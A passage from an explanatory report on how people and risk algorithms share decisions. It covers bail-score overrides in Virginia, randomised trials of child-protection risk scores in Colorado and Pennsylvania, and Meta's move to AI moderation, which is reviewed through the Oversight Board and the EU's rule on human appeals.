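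The share of judges who appear to be mistaken depends on what researchers assume about judges' aims. Rambachan (2024), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, made weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. This is a safer estimate of how common real mistakes are, but it doesn't refute the 90 per cent, because it is a minimum and comes from a different study of bail.

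Values can't explain all of judges' decisions, though. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) examined bail decisions in which the law told judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. A preference for strictness would explain why some judges jailed more people, but not why they took the additional prisoners from every level of risk instead of starting with the riskiest.

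The judges in that study also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones. Judges may properly consider the seriousness of the offence at sentencing, but in these bail hearings the law allowed them to consider it only as evidence of risk. Whether an override is a value judgement or an error can therefore depend on which values the law allows the judge to consider at that stage.

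Another problem is the choice of which outcome to predict. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that many tools predict rearrest because nobody has data on all the crimes people commit, and that American police arrest Black people more often than white people for similar conduct. A judge who discounts the high score of someone from a heavily policed area may predict crimes more accurately, even if they predict arrests less accurately. The article calls choosing an outcome and a measure of accuracy "normative exercises", so people make some of the value judgements before they compare judges with machines.

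### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Virginia's tool is more than twenty years old, but many courts still use similar technology. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most of the risk tools in use rely on older statistical methods, and could identify only one court or parole system using more advanced machine learning. The results therefore show how judges treat simple scores, but not how they would treat a system that could read the whole case file.

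Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) later ran a randomised trial, covering 1,891 cases, of the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool that adds up points for nine factors. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but made about as many errors as judges who did not see them. Following the tool in every case would have led to more errors, mainly because its recommendations were too harsh. This contrasts with Angelova and colleagues' result, and suggests that the value of an override depends on the quality of the tool as well as the judge.

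Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most, and they see no sign of automation bias in the available studies. In Virginia, the score's influence declined over time. Its effect at the cutoff was greatest in the first two years, and judges diverted 45–50 per cent of the defendants recommended for diversion in the early years but only 35–40 per cent later.

Judges who depart from the risk score may each do so in a fairly consistent way. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that judges often follow stable rules, but the rules vary from judge to judge, so similar cases end differently. If leniency to the young is one of these rules, a 20-year-old's sentence will depend partly on which judge hears the case. Even if each judge is making a sincere value judgement, it is hard to see why the defendant's liberty should depend on the chance assignment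 of a judge.

A legislature could settle the matter in advance by removing age from the score or setting a more generous cutoff for young defendants. Removing age would make the score less accurate, since age is among the strongest predictors of future offending, but the choice would be public and apply to everyone. Virginia made a similar change in 2013, when it dropped the socio-economic items from the checklist. Stevenson and Doleac found no resulting change in incarceration, sentence length, racial disparities or reoffending, possibly because judges were by then paying little attention to the score.

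## Child protection: social workers deciding with a risk score beside them

Each weekday morning in a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers decide which reported families will get a visit from an investigator. Most of the reports come from people the law requires to report suspected abuse or neglect, such as teachers, doctors and police officers. One worker looks up the family's records, another types notes, and the team talks until everyone agrees, often within a few minutes. The teams send an investigator to about 30 per cent of families, and many of the others never learn that anyone reported them.

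If the team leaves a family alone, a child may stay with someone who is hurting them, but a visit from an investigator burdens a harmless family and often stigmatises it. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, add that agencies have a reason to investigate too much, because a child's death brings bad publicity and political pressure. Teams also have to consider whether they treat poor and minority families fairly, and they don't have the staff to visit everyone. The law settles some cases. Teams must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse, for example, but can't investigate a family with a long record if the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect.

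Virginia's judges also saw a risk score beside the case, but the score was not assigned to judges at random. In a randomised trial in Colorado, Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, compared teams' decisions with and without a score and then followed the children through hospital records.

### What the score predicts

The team sees the score after someone has read the report aloud. It runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the chance that the agency will remove the child to foster care within two years. A score of 1 means a chance of under 0.5 per cent, a score of 15 means 14 per cent and a score of 20 means 48 per cent. The score comes from a logistic regression that the developers fitted to about 500,000 past records. Given one child who was later removed and one who was not, the model ranks the removed child as higher risk about 76 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for Virginia's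 tool for predicting reoffending is 58 per cent.

The formula draws on several hundred facts, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. It excludes race, ethnicity and disability. It also excludes the new report, because the text of incoming reports never reaches the state servers that calculate the score. Workers could look up nearly all the facts it uses themselves, so the score mainly saves them the work of putting a long history together.

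Removal is a decision by the agency and the courts, so the formula partly predicts what officials will do. The developers chose to predict removal because it is one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in the agency's data. An older tool in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, originally predicted new reports as well as removals. The county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

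Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) reports that the Allegheny score tracks injuries as well as foster care, which critics consider only a stand-in for harm. The 5 per cent of children with the highest risk had almost three times the injury rate of the lower-risk half, and ten times the rate of abusive injury, self-harm and suicide. In Colorado, children with higher scores also later had more of the hospital visits that researchers associate with maltreatment. These findings are good evidence against the claim that the score measures only officials' habits, but they don't show that a high-scoring child needs a visit.

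### Risk and the benefit of a visit

Suppose a team has one investigator free and two reports to consider. The numbers are invented.

| | Chance of serious harm without a visit | Chance with a visit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child A, score 20 | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Child B, score 6 | 12% | 4% | 8 points |

An investigator saw A's family last month and the agency is already working with them, so another visit would add little. B's mother has a new partner whom B fears and nobody from the agency has met. A team that ranks children by risk sends the investigator to A, while one that ranks them by the benefit of acting sends the investigator to B and prevents four times as much harm.

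This is a realistic problem in Colorado, where the agency had investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year. It is still a factual question about cause and effect, like Prat's question of what admitting students with high grades does for a university. The value trade-off comes afterwards, when the team asks whether a reduction of 2 points, or 8, is worth the intrusion.

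### The Colorado trial

The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020, and its final sample contains 4,681 children. It randomised which households' scores the teams could see, and a household kept its assignment if it was reported again. Workers did not have to use the score, but they recorded it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

Hospital visits for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams had access to the score, a difference of about three visits per hundred children. An earlier version of the paper gave 29 per cent. The newer figure falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills prefer an index that combines six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs and emergencies that better care might have prevented. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).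 All six components fell, but most of the declines were not clear-cut. The share of children with extremely high values on the index dropped from 1.5 to about 0.6 per cent, but the researchers had not planned that comparison or specified how to combine the six outcomes in advance.

A technical fault hid the score from the teams for 11 per cent of the children in the score group. Those children did no better than the control group, which makes the result more believable. The teams also investigated the same share of families with and without the score, so the improvement did not come from investigating more families.

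The score may have narrowed the racial gap in investigations, but the evidence is weaker than the main estimate suggests. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, according to the main regression (the paper's text gives 60). With the score, the gap almost disappeared. But the sample includes only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared may have as few as 23. When Grimon and Mills add hospital records to identify race, the estimated reduction is about half as large and no longer significant. Their preregistered analysis, which uses the full range of scores, is also inconclusive. The estimates all show less investigation of low-risk Black children when teams had the score. There was no detectable rise in harm among these children, though the sample could easily be too small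 to reveal one.

Why might a score have this effect? In the paper's mathematical model, a worker who is unsure about a child falls back on the average for similar children:

estimated risk = (1 − γ) × average risk + γ × what the worker observes

Here γ is the reliability of the observation, between 0 and 1. If the average risk is 10 and this child's risk looks like 4, the worker's estimate is 7 when γ is 0.5 and 5.2 when γ is 0.8. Better information therefore reduces the influence of the average, which matters most when the average is a stereotype. Grimon and Mills also suggest that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of with other Black children. In the model, however, the worker's only task is to estimate risk accurately, and there is no term for how much intrusion is too much.

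The current version also corrects a software error that had made the reduction in health disparities look highly statistically significant. The estimated gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income still shrink by more than half, but none of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero.

### What changed in the discussion

The chance of an investigation hardly varied with the score, whether or not the team could see it, so more visits to high-scoring families do not explain why the children were safer.

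Teams with the score did choose different families to investigate. The households had been divided at random, so both groups of children started out in about the same danger. Among the children whom the teams decided not to investigate, those in the score group later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower. No one had investigated either group, so the most likely reason is that teams with the score were better at recognising which children they could safely leave alone. Among the families that were investigated, the share of children with a recorded injury was 6 per cent without the score and 11 per cent with it, although the investigators did not normally see the score.

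Grimon and Mills propose that the score saved the team from having to piece together a family's history, which left them more attention for the current allegation. The discussion notes give some support for this. The share mentioning siblings or custody rose by 4 percentage points from 59 per cent, and the share using words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" rose by about the same amount from 65 per cent. These changes are small, and the measure is crude because a word count can't show whether anyone reasoned well. The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear". That fits the proposed explanation, but it also fits another that the researchers can't rule out, which is that any number on the screen would have reminded people to think about the family's past.

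The meetings did not get noticeably shorter. If the explanation is right, the software freed attention within a discussion the agency had already set aside for hard decisions. This is a better arrangement than in the clinics, where nobody had reserved the saved time for such decisions.

However, the teams improved mostly at factual judgements. The hospital data show that they became better at finding children in danger, which involves prediction and an understanding of what a visit can achieve. Hospital records cannot show whether they struck the right balance between a child's safety and a family's privacy.

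### What the algorithm would have done alone

Grimon and Mills could not test the algorithm without people, because the law requires some investigations that it would skip and forbids others that it would order. They estimated the result instead. They ranked the control group by score, supposed that the algorithm would investigate the top 30 per cent, and compared its choices with the teams':

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
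|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Outcome known | Assume the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Team did not investigate | Assume a visit reduces harm by some amount, and try a range of amounts | Outcome known |

The assumption in the top right, that the visits the algorithm skipped would have done no good, favours the algorithm. Even so, teams with the score did better than the algorithm alone for any realistic benefit of a visit. The difference could be due to chance, so the abstract's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation is too confident about harm. The fairness estimate needs fewer assumptions, because it depends only on whom the algorithm would select. The algorithm would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did on their own.

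The calculation assumes that a visit helps every child equally, but the main argument for letting workers depart from the score is that some children benefit much more than others. The calculation also leaves the whole decision to a formula that was never meant to make it and has no access to the new report. The result is a good reason not to replace the team with this score. A system that could also read what the caller said might do considerably better, and Grimon and Mills accept that richer data could help.

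They also tested an imaginary rule with perfect foresight, which investigated the 30 per cent of children who later came to the most harm. Even perfect foresight is of limited use if a visit can't prevent much harm, so the rule beat the teams only if a visit reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation, roughly the gap between children who go into foster care and those who do not.

A county could instead keep the team but require an investigation above a certain score. When teams couldn't see the score, the children scoring 20 whom they did not investigate went on to suffer almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average, compared with 0.1 when teams could see it. Showing workers the score had therefore already achieved most of the possible gain from a compulsory rule. Allegheny County does use such a rule for its highest scores, though supervisors can override it.

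### Northampton and other counties

The second randomised trial took place in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, whose hotline handles about 8,000 calls a year (Centre for Social Data Analytics, *CSDA contracted to build decision aid tool for Northampton County, PA*, 2021). *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors saw the score alongside the usual records when they decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew.

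The risk score changed decisions as one would expect in Northampton but not in Colorado. The difference may come from the kind of decision being made. Colorado's teams were choosing whom to visit, and a high score often meant a family the agency already knew. Northampton's supervisors could also respond to a high score by giving a known family more help or by removing the child.

It is harder to say whether Northampton's children were better off. Grimon and Mills found no clear change in repeat reports in Colorado, and they consider such reports a noisy measure of a child's welfare. The extra removals could also directly explain some of Northampton's decline, since neighbours are less likely to report concerns about a child who is no longer at home. Removal may have protected those children, but it also separated them from their parents, and a count of later reports doesn't measure the harm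 of that separation.

Haim and Vaithianathan found a third pattern in a large western county, where the software could show the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 records, access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some others to a less intrusive track. It made no difference for high-risk families, and the effect faded with time, as it had among Virginia's judges. Vaithianathan led the team that developed the Colorado tool and so had a stake in the result, but such limited effects do not suggest overselling.

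Transcripts of caseworkers' conversations help to explain why the results vary. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that workers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that it relied too much on history and took no account of context, and they seldom changed their minds. They did not object in principle to using an algorithm. If workers elsewhere behave similarly, a score's effect will depend largely on whether the agency can still do something useful in the extreme cases.

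### When people add to a machine's output

Such success is far from guaranteed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people and machines together often did worse than the better of the two alone. Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time, a machine 80 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent. The person does better with the machine's help, but the machine alone is more accurate still, so anyone who cared only about accuracy would leave the decision to it.

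Neither child-protection trial contradicts this finding outright. Both compared people who had a score with people who did not, which corresponds to the step from 70 to 75. Only Colorado has a comparison with the machine alone, and that is an estimate. The 106 experiments also varied enormously. Margondai and colleagues report that 97.7 per cent of the variation in results was due to something other than chance, and that most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's language models. The overall pattern is a reason not to assume that a person always improves the result, but it is a poor guide to what will happen in any particular office.

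Conditions in Colorado were unusually good for combining human judgement with a score. The workers had heard the report, which the formula did not use, and they knew the score left it out. Their training used examples of children whose score and allegation pointed in opposite directions, and at the end of the trial supervisors still remembered that the score summarised only a family's history. A worker who knows this has no reason to be reassured about a new allegation by a score of 3. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that combinations of people and machines work better when people have more information than the machine about part of a task and know which part it is.

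The teams also decided as a group, so someone had to state a reason aloud and a colleague could object. Grimon and Mills found that the score improved fairness more on some measures when the team was larger, but workers were not randomly assigned to teams, and they could not detect a similar advantage for children's safety. The evidence for group discussion is therefore weaker than the evidence for private information, and neither trial varied any of these conditions to test which mattered.

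Workers have this private information partly because the agency deliberately kept the formula's inputs narrow, which was simpler and reminded workers that their own diligence still counted. Grimon and Mills think it could be essential to preserve some area in which people know more than the algorithm. That is sensible where the law requires a person to decide anyway. But if a system that used more information would protect more children, withholding the report from it would preserve the workers' contribution while leaving some children unprotected. The workers would then need a different justification for making the decision, such as the right of an accountable official to decide when the state may enter a family's home.

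### Objections from families and critics

The campaign group NCCPR (2019) calls the Allegheny score an invisible "scarlet number" and argues that such models produce enormous numbers of false alarms. The Colorado figures partly support this. More than half the children with the highest possible score, and 86 per cent of those with a score of 15, will not enter foster care within two years. Defenders can reply that a child may be in danger without being removed, and that a false alarm in Colorado leads only to a conversation among social workers, who also raise false alarms. The reply is weaker where a high score triggers an investigation by default.

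Research mostly does not support the related fear that workers will stop thinking for themselves. Wildeman's caseworkers were more inclined to dismiss the score than to defer to it, and Colorado's teams did not follow it mechanically. In an interview with Statecraft, a speaker from the Allegheny agency's side also says that the county pairs the score with its call screeners' insight rather than replacing them with it, though the agency has an interest in saying so.

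Critics also argue that a formula trained on past decisions will repeat the biases in them. A 2022 Associated Press investigation reported that Allegheny's tool flagged Black children disproportionately. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, reply that racial disparities in the county's decisions shrank once workers had the tool. Two of the three helped design it, which is a reason for caution. Both claims can be true, because a biased score may still be less biased than workers' unaided decisions. The evidence on poverty is less reassuring. Haim and Vaithianathan cite research in which similar tools, used later in the process, led some counties to investigate more low-income families.

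Secrecy is the objection with the weakest answer. The Associated Press found that families in Allegheny and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores, so they can't be sure what part the algorithm played. In Colorado the list of possible inputs is public, but an agreement between the county and the designers keeps secret which of them the formula uses. Patients waiting for a lung transplant can at least read the weights that determine their place in the queue. If a mother's file wrongly records an old allegation, she can't find out that it raised her child's score, and the team that meets the next morning has only a few minutes to notice the error.

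## Meta: software moderates, people take appeals and disputed cases

Colorado's teams talked through the reports they received, if only for a few minutes, but a report on Facebook may never reach a person. In November 2025 a user posted a short video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women, because white people did that too. The video was a fake, apparently made with AI, and the sound did not quite match the councillor's facial movements. The councillor and one other person reported it, and both appealed when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, left it up. No human reviewer at Meta looked at it at either stage. The other person then appealed to the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews a few of Meta's decisions. The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) gives the history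 of the case.

Software alone checks most posts. It compares images with material that reviewers have already banned, and it estimates whether other posts break Meta's rules. It removes some posts, leaves nearly all the others alone and sends a small share to reviewers, along with some of those that users report. In the third quarter of 2025 people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on the two platforms, and Meta removed less than 1 per cent, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). People write the rules, and they become involved again when a user objects to a decision. The user can appeal to Meta and then to the Board.

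### The change of 2026

The same December 2025 report presents the five-step argument as a company plan. Meta expected to need less human review where automation was easy, and to focus human expertise on "the most sensitive and difficult areas of enforcement".

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It would use each system only once that system had consistently done better than existing methods. People would design, train and evaluate the systems, and would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as reports to the police and appeals from users whose accounts Meta had disabled. A fuller statement, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), says that people write the policies and make the final decision on those account appeals. It also says that users can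 still appeal a decision about a single post, but doesn't commit Meta to having a person read the appeal.

Meta's software was already deciding most moderation cases without human review. By June 2026, large language models had also taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise that share to more than 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year.

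People inside the company told the newspaper that the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied that this was the motive and cited quality instead. The first visible effect on reviewers was job losses, mainly among contractors at firms whose contracts Meta did not renew. Meta plans to strengthen its own specialist team, so a smaller group may have more time for each hard case, but it has published no evidence that reviewers now spend longer on them.

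Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, the route to automating judgement that Agrawal and colleagues described in 2018. With fewer reviewers, Meta will have fewer new decisions to train the models on as slang and politics change.

### Meta's case for automation

No workforce could read everything people post on Facebook, and human reviewers have to look at some of the worst of it. Having software handle repetitive reviews of graphic material would spare them harm, which is a good reason to automate even if accuracy stays the same. Meta also says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. Wider coverage doesn't guarantee accuracy, but speakers of small languages may have had no competent reviewer before.

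In Meta's early tests, one system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, all of which review teams had missed. Another caught twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. A third detected an account takeover from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, which would have looked suspicious to a person only when seen together.

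Most of these successes involve questions of fact. Deciding whether somebody has stolen an account, for example, doesn't require weighing the thief's interests against the owner's. The tests are strong evidence that software should take such routine decisions, but weak evidence about whether it should judge political satire or a fake quotation.

Meta says that in its moderation tests, language models made 13 per cent fewer errors than people and found 10 per cent more violations. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that one insider disagreed that the company was ready, because the models still removed or hid harmless posts and the rollout lacked oversight. Both accounts could be true, since models that make fewer errors than people can still make many.

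The Board's co-chairs cautiously welcomed the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues accept most of the benefits Meta lists, but warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and may not keep up with a sudden crisis. They ask Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

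### What the error rates measure

Meta's main published measure of accuracy is *precision*, the share of removed posts that broke the rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of removed posts. Two people may check the same post, with a third to break ties. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90 per cent on Facebook and above 87 per cent on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it averaged about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Removals therefore do not seem to have become less accurate overall as language models took over more of the reviewing. Meta changed other things in the same period, so the models may not have caused the improvement on Instagram.

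About one removal in eleven or twelve was still a mistake. Meta estimates that it wrongly removes less than 0.1 per cent of all content, but if people posted 200 billion items in a quarter, 0.1 per cent would be 200 million. Automated errors can also rise suddenly. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a short time, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

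Overall precision is also a poor measure of accuracy on posts that involve value conflicts. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92 per cent precision and 8 million posts for violence with 60 per cent precision (both precision figures are invented), overall precision would be 91 per cent, even though two in five removals for violence would be wrong.

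Precision doesn't count harmful posts that stay up, such as the councillor's video. To track these, Meta estimates *prevalence*, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models. This is plausible, but Meta had also said it would start using AI to measure prevalence, so the two figures may not be fully comparable. Some earlier shifts in prevalence came from changes in how Meta trained its reviewers.

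A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. When the Board asked about the councillor's video, Meta concluded that it broke no rule. If software had removed the video in November 2025, a labeller who read the rules as Meta did would have recorded a mistake. The Board later decided that removing it was correct. An error rate is meaningful for spam, where nearly everyone agrees on the answer, but for disputed cases it mostly measures agreement with whoever does the labelling.

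### Which posts reach a person

Sending reviewers only the posts that the software is unsure about seems a sensible use of their time, but it works only if the software tends to be unsure when it is wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software classifies 98,000 of 100,000 posts with high confidence and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. It has low confidence about the other 2,000, and its best guess would be wrong for 40 per cent of them. Reviewers who read all 2,000 can correct 800 errors, but another 980 are in the posts that nobody reads. A better model would make fewer errors, but a growing share of the remaining errors might be made with high confidence.

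Reports and appeals are meant to catch what the software misses. They failed to do so in the councillor's case, and they had failed before. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a case in which a user reported an AI-generated image of an Indian woman as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without review, then automatically closed the appeal. Meta removed the image only after the Board had selected the case. In both cases someone had told Meta about the problem, but reviewers' attention was scarce and software decided which complaints received it.

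Some people can get Meta to review a post more easily than others. A councillor who reported a fake video of herself did not get a review, but London's Metropolitan Police got one by asking. In January 2022 an Instagram account posted a clip of a drill music track, and the police asked Meta to review all posts containing the song because of concerns about gang violence. They may have had good reason to ask. Meta reviewed the post and took it down. According to Meta's *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board* (2025), the Board overturned that decision and recommended that users be able to appeal to it against decisions made through Meta's internal escalation process.

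### One wrong decision, repeated

A human reviewer's decision can also have a much wider effect than intended. When a Meta reviewer decides that an image breaks the rules, the company can add the image to a *Media Matching Service bank*, and software then removes identical images wherever they appear.

Meta wrongly put a cartoon about police violence in Colombia into one of these banks, and the software removed it from many people's posts. The Oversight Board found that 215 users had appealed and that reviewers had agreed with 210 of them (98 per cent). Reviewers could reverse each removal, but their decisions did not lead anyone to correct the bank. The cartoon stayed there until the case reached the Board, and the software kept removing it from posts.

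The Board recommended that Meta reassess banked material when many people successfully appeal against its removal. Meta agreed in part, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. This remedy is easy to apply because the software can count successful appeals without interpreting the cartoon, but it works only if people appeal and somebody reads their appeals.

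Matching can spread good decisions too. Once Meta accepted that the explicit image should come down, it added the image to a bank so that software could remove other copies. Language models are likely to have a similar effect, because a model that misreads a phrase will probably misread it in everybody's posts, whereas a thousand reviewers would disagree with one another. Their disagreement limits how far any one misreading can spread, but it is also unfair to users, just as it was unfair that a defendant's sentence in Virginia depended partly on the judge.

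### How the Oversight Board decides

The Board began work in 2020 and has 21 members, including academics, former journalists and people from civil society. Bhattacharya reports in *Meta’s Oversight Board races to govern the AI surge* that it chooses the cases it expects to have the greatest lasting effect. Nearly all appeals therefore fail before any member considers their merits. Between October 2020 and the end of 2021, users sent the Board more than a million appeals, and it published 20 decisions. It has since become faster, but one of its recent decisions is only number 51 in its series for 2026.

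The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta. *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three kinds: standard decisions after an in-depth review, expedited decisions for emergencies, and summary decisions for cases in which Meta reverses itself after the Board asks about them. One recent summary decision concerned an educational video about the anatomy of the vulva, which Meta had removed from Instagram and then restored. Meta also reversed itself on the cartoon and the explicit image as soon as it looked again. In such cases the Board does little weighing of values and is instead checking Meta's decisions for it, at great expense per post.

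In a disputed case, the Board compares Meta's decision with the company's own policies and values. The values include giving people a voice, but also safety, privacy, dignity and authenticity, so they often conflict. The Board then applies a test from international human rights law, which was written for governments but which Meta has committed itself to respecting. A restriction on expression has to pass all three parts:

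- *Legality*: the rule is public and clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
- *Legitimate aim*: the restriction serves a recognised purpose, such as protecting other people's rights.
- *Necessity and proportionality*: no milder measure would achieve that purpose, and the restriction does not cost more than it is worth.

The test puts the considerations in order and requires a reason at each step, rather than assigning weights as the lung formula does. This makes a decision easier to criticise, but two careful people may still disagree.

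### The decision on the councillor's video

The Board examined the video under three policies. It found no grounds for removal under the rules on bullying and harassment, because an elected politician is a public figure and gets less protection than a private person.

Under Meta's rules on hateful conduct, the outcome depended on whom the video attacked. Meta thought it accused only some refugees of sexual violence, which the rules allow. A majority of the Board thought it accused refugees as a group, which the rules forbid, and ordered Meta to take it down. A minority thought the real target was the politician's supposed opinions, which would make the video political speech that Meta should need a stronger reason to remove.

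Most Board members said they would have left the video up with a "High Risk AI" label if it had not been hateful. Some thought this too restrictive and preferred the milder "AI Info" label. Others would have removed the video as misinformation, because the harm was serious and Meta seldom applies its labels.

The three-part test helps explain why the majority could accept a label for deception but not for hatred. Both restrictions have a legitimate aim, the first to protect voters and the councillor from a lie and the second to protect refugees from abuse. A label may be enough to deal with the lie, because viewers learn from it that the councillor never said those words. It does much less about the accusation against refugees, which viewers can believe whoever is speaking, so removal is easier to justify as necessary there. Legality is the weakest point, because Meta and the Board read the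 same rule in opposite ways and an ordinary user could hardly have predicted which reading would be applied.

This case involved a trade-off between values, and the people who considered it had time, expertise and the power to change the result. They still disagreed. Meta's staff would have left the video up, the Board's majority took it down, and its minority agreed with Meta's outcome for a different reason. This isn't a failure, since the five-step argument doesn't depend on agreement, but it shows that "send it to a person" is an incomplete instruction, because the result can depend on who decides.

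The ruling came on 17 September 2026, ten months after the video appeared and too late to affect most of the post's roughly 5,000 views. The Board has more influence through its recommendations, which can change the rules for every later post. Here it asked for stronger policies on deepfakes, including heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive ones. It also wants Meta to prioritise AI-generated content when users report it, according to Bell's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (2026). That would address the failure that kept the video away from reviewers. However, Meta does not have to follow the Board's recommendations. By the end of 2025 it had committed to implement, or to explore whether it could implement, 80 per cent of the 326 it had answered, but exploring a recommendation may not lead to any change.

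Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, told Bhattacharya that AI had multiplied the problems the Board was set up to monitor. She thought it would need more members, or more research staff and faster procedures. More members would help with urgent cases, but no plausible number could read a million appeals. The Board can do more by examining how Meta selects posts for review, and it has started to. In October 2026 it asked for public comments on how to design escalation to human reviewers, as part of research into moderation by language models (Oversight Board, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). Its early access to Meta's new system for this research is confidential, so outsiders will depend on the Board's account of what it finds.

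Account bans test Meta's promise of a human decision in some cases. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Board had "due process concerns" about how the company handles bans. A human reviewer is little help to users who can't work out which rule they have broken. On 2 December the Board took up another ban, of an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name.

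### The European Union's rule on appeals

In the European Union, the law requires Meta to involve people in appeals. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Users can complain if a platform removed their post or if they reported illegal content and disagree with the decision. Under Article 20, platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Software can therefore make the first decision alone and help with the appeal, but it can't decide the appeal by itself. When a platform restricts a post, it must also give its reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision.

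The Scottish councillor could not rely on this rule, because the United Kingdom has left the Union.

Users in the Union can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, although its decisions do not bind the platform. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and more than doubled its team of reviewers in Dublin, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Demand for human review can evidently grow while platforms automate, but much of this growth may come from people learning that the body exists, since it only began accepting disputes in November 2024.

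Appeals Centre Europe's reviewers disagreed with the platforms in 59 per cent of the cases where they could see the content in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026). The rate was 52 per cent for posts that platforms had removed and 63 per cent for posts they had left up. These figures cover several companies, and they do not contradict Meta's claim that about 91 per cent of its removals are correct. A platform can be right about most removals and still lose most disputes over them if wronged users are more likely to complain. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. If half of the wronged users complain, and 4 per cent of the others do, there will be about 81 complaints, of which 45, or 55 per cent, will be justified.

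People reviewing complaints find far more mistakes per hour than they would in a random sample of removals, which is a good argument for putting them at this stage. This only helps if they read the complaints. The Act sets no minimum time for each one, so a platform in a hurry could ask staff to approve the software's answer with a click. That raises the question of how much a person must do for a decision to be human in more than name.

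## European law: when a human decision counts as one

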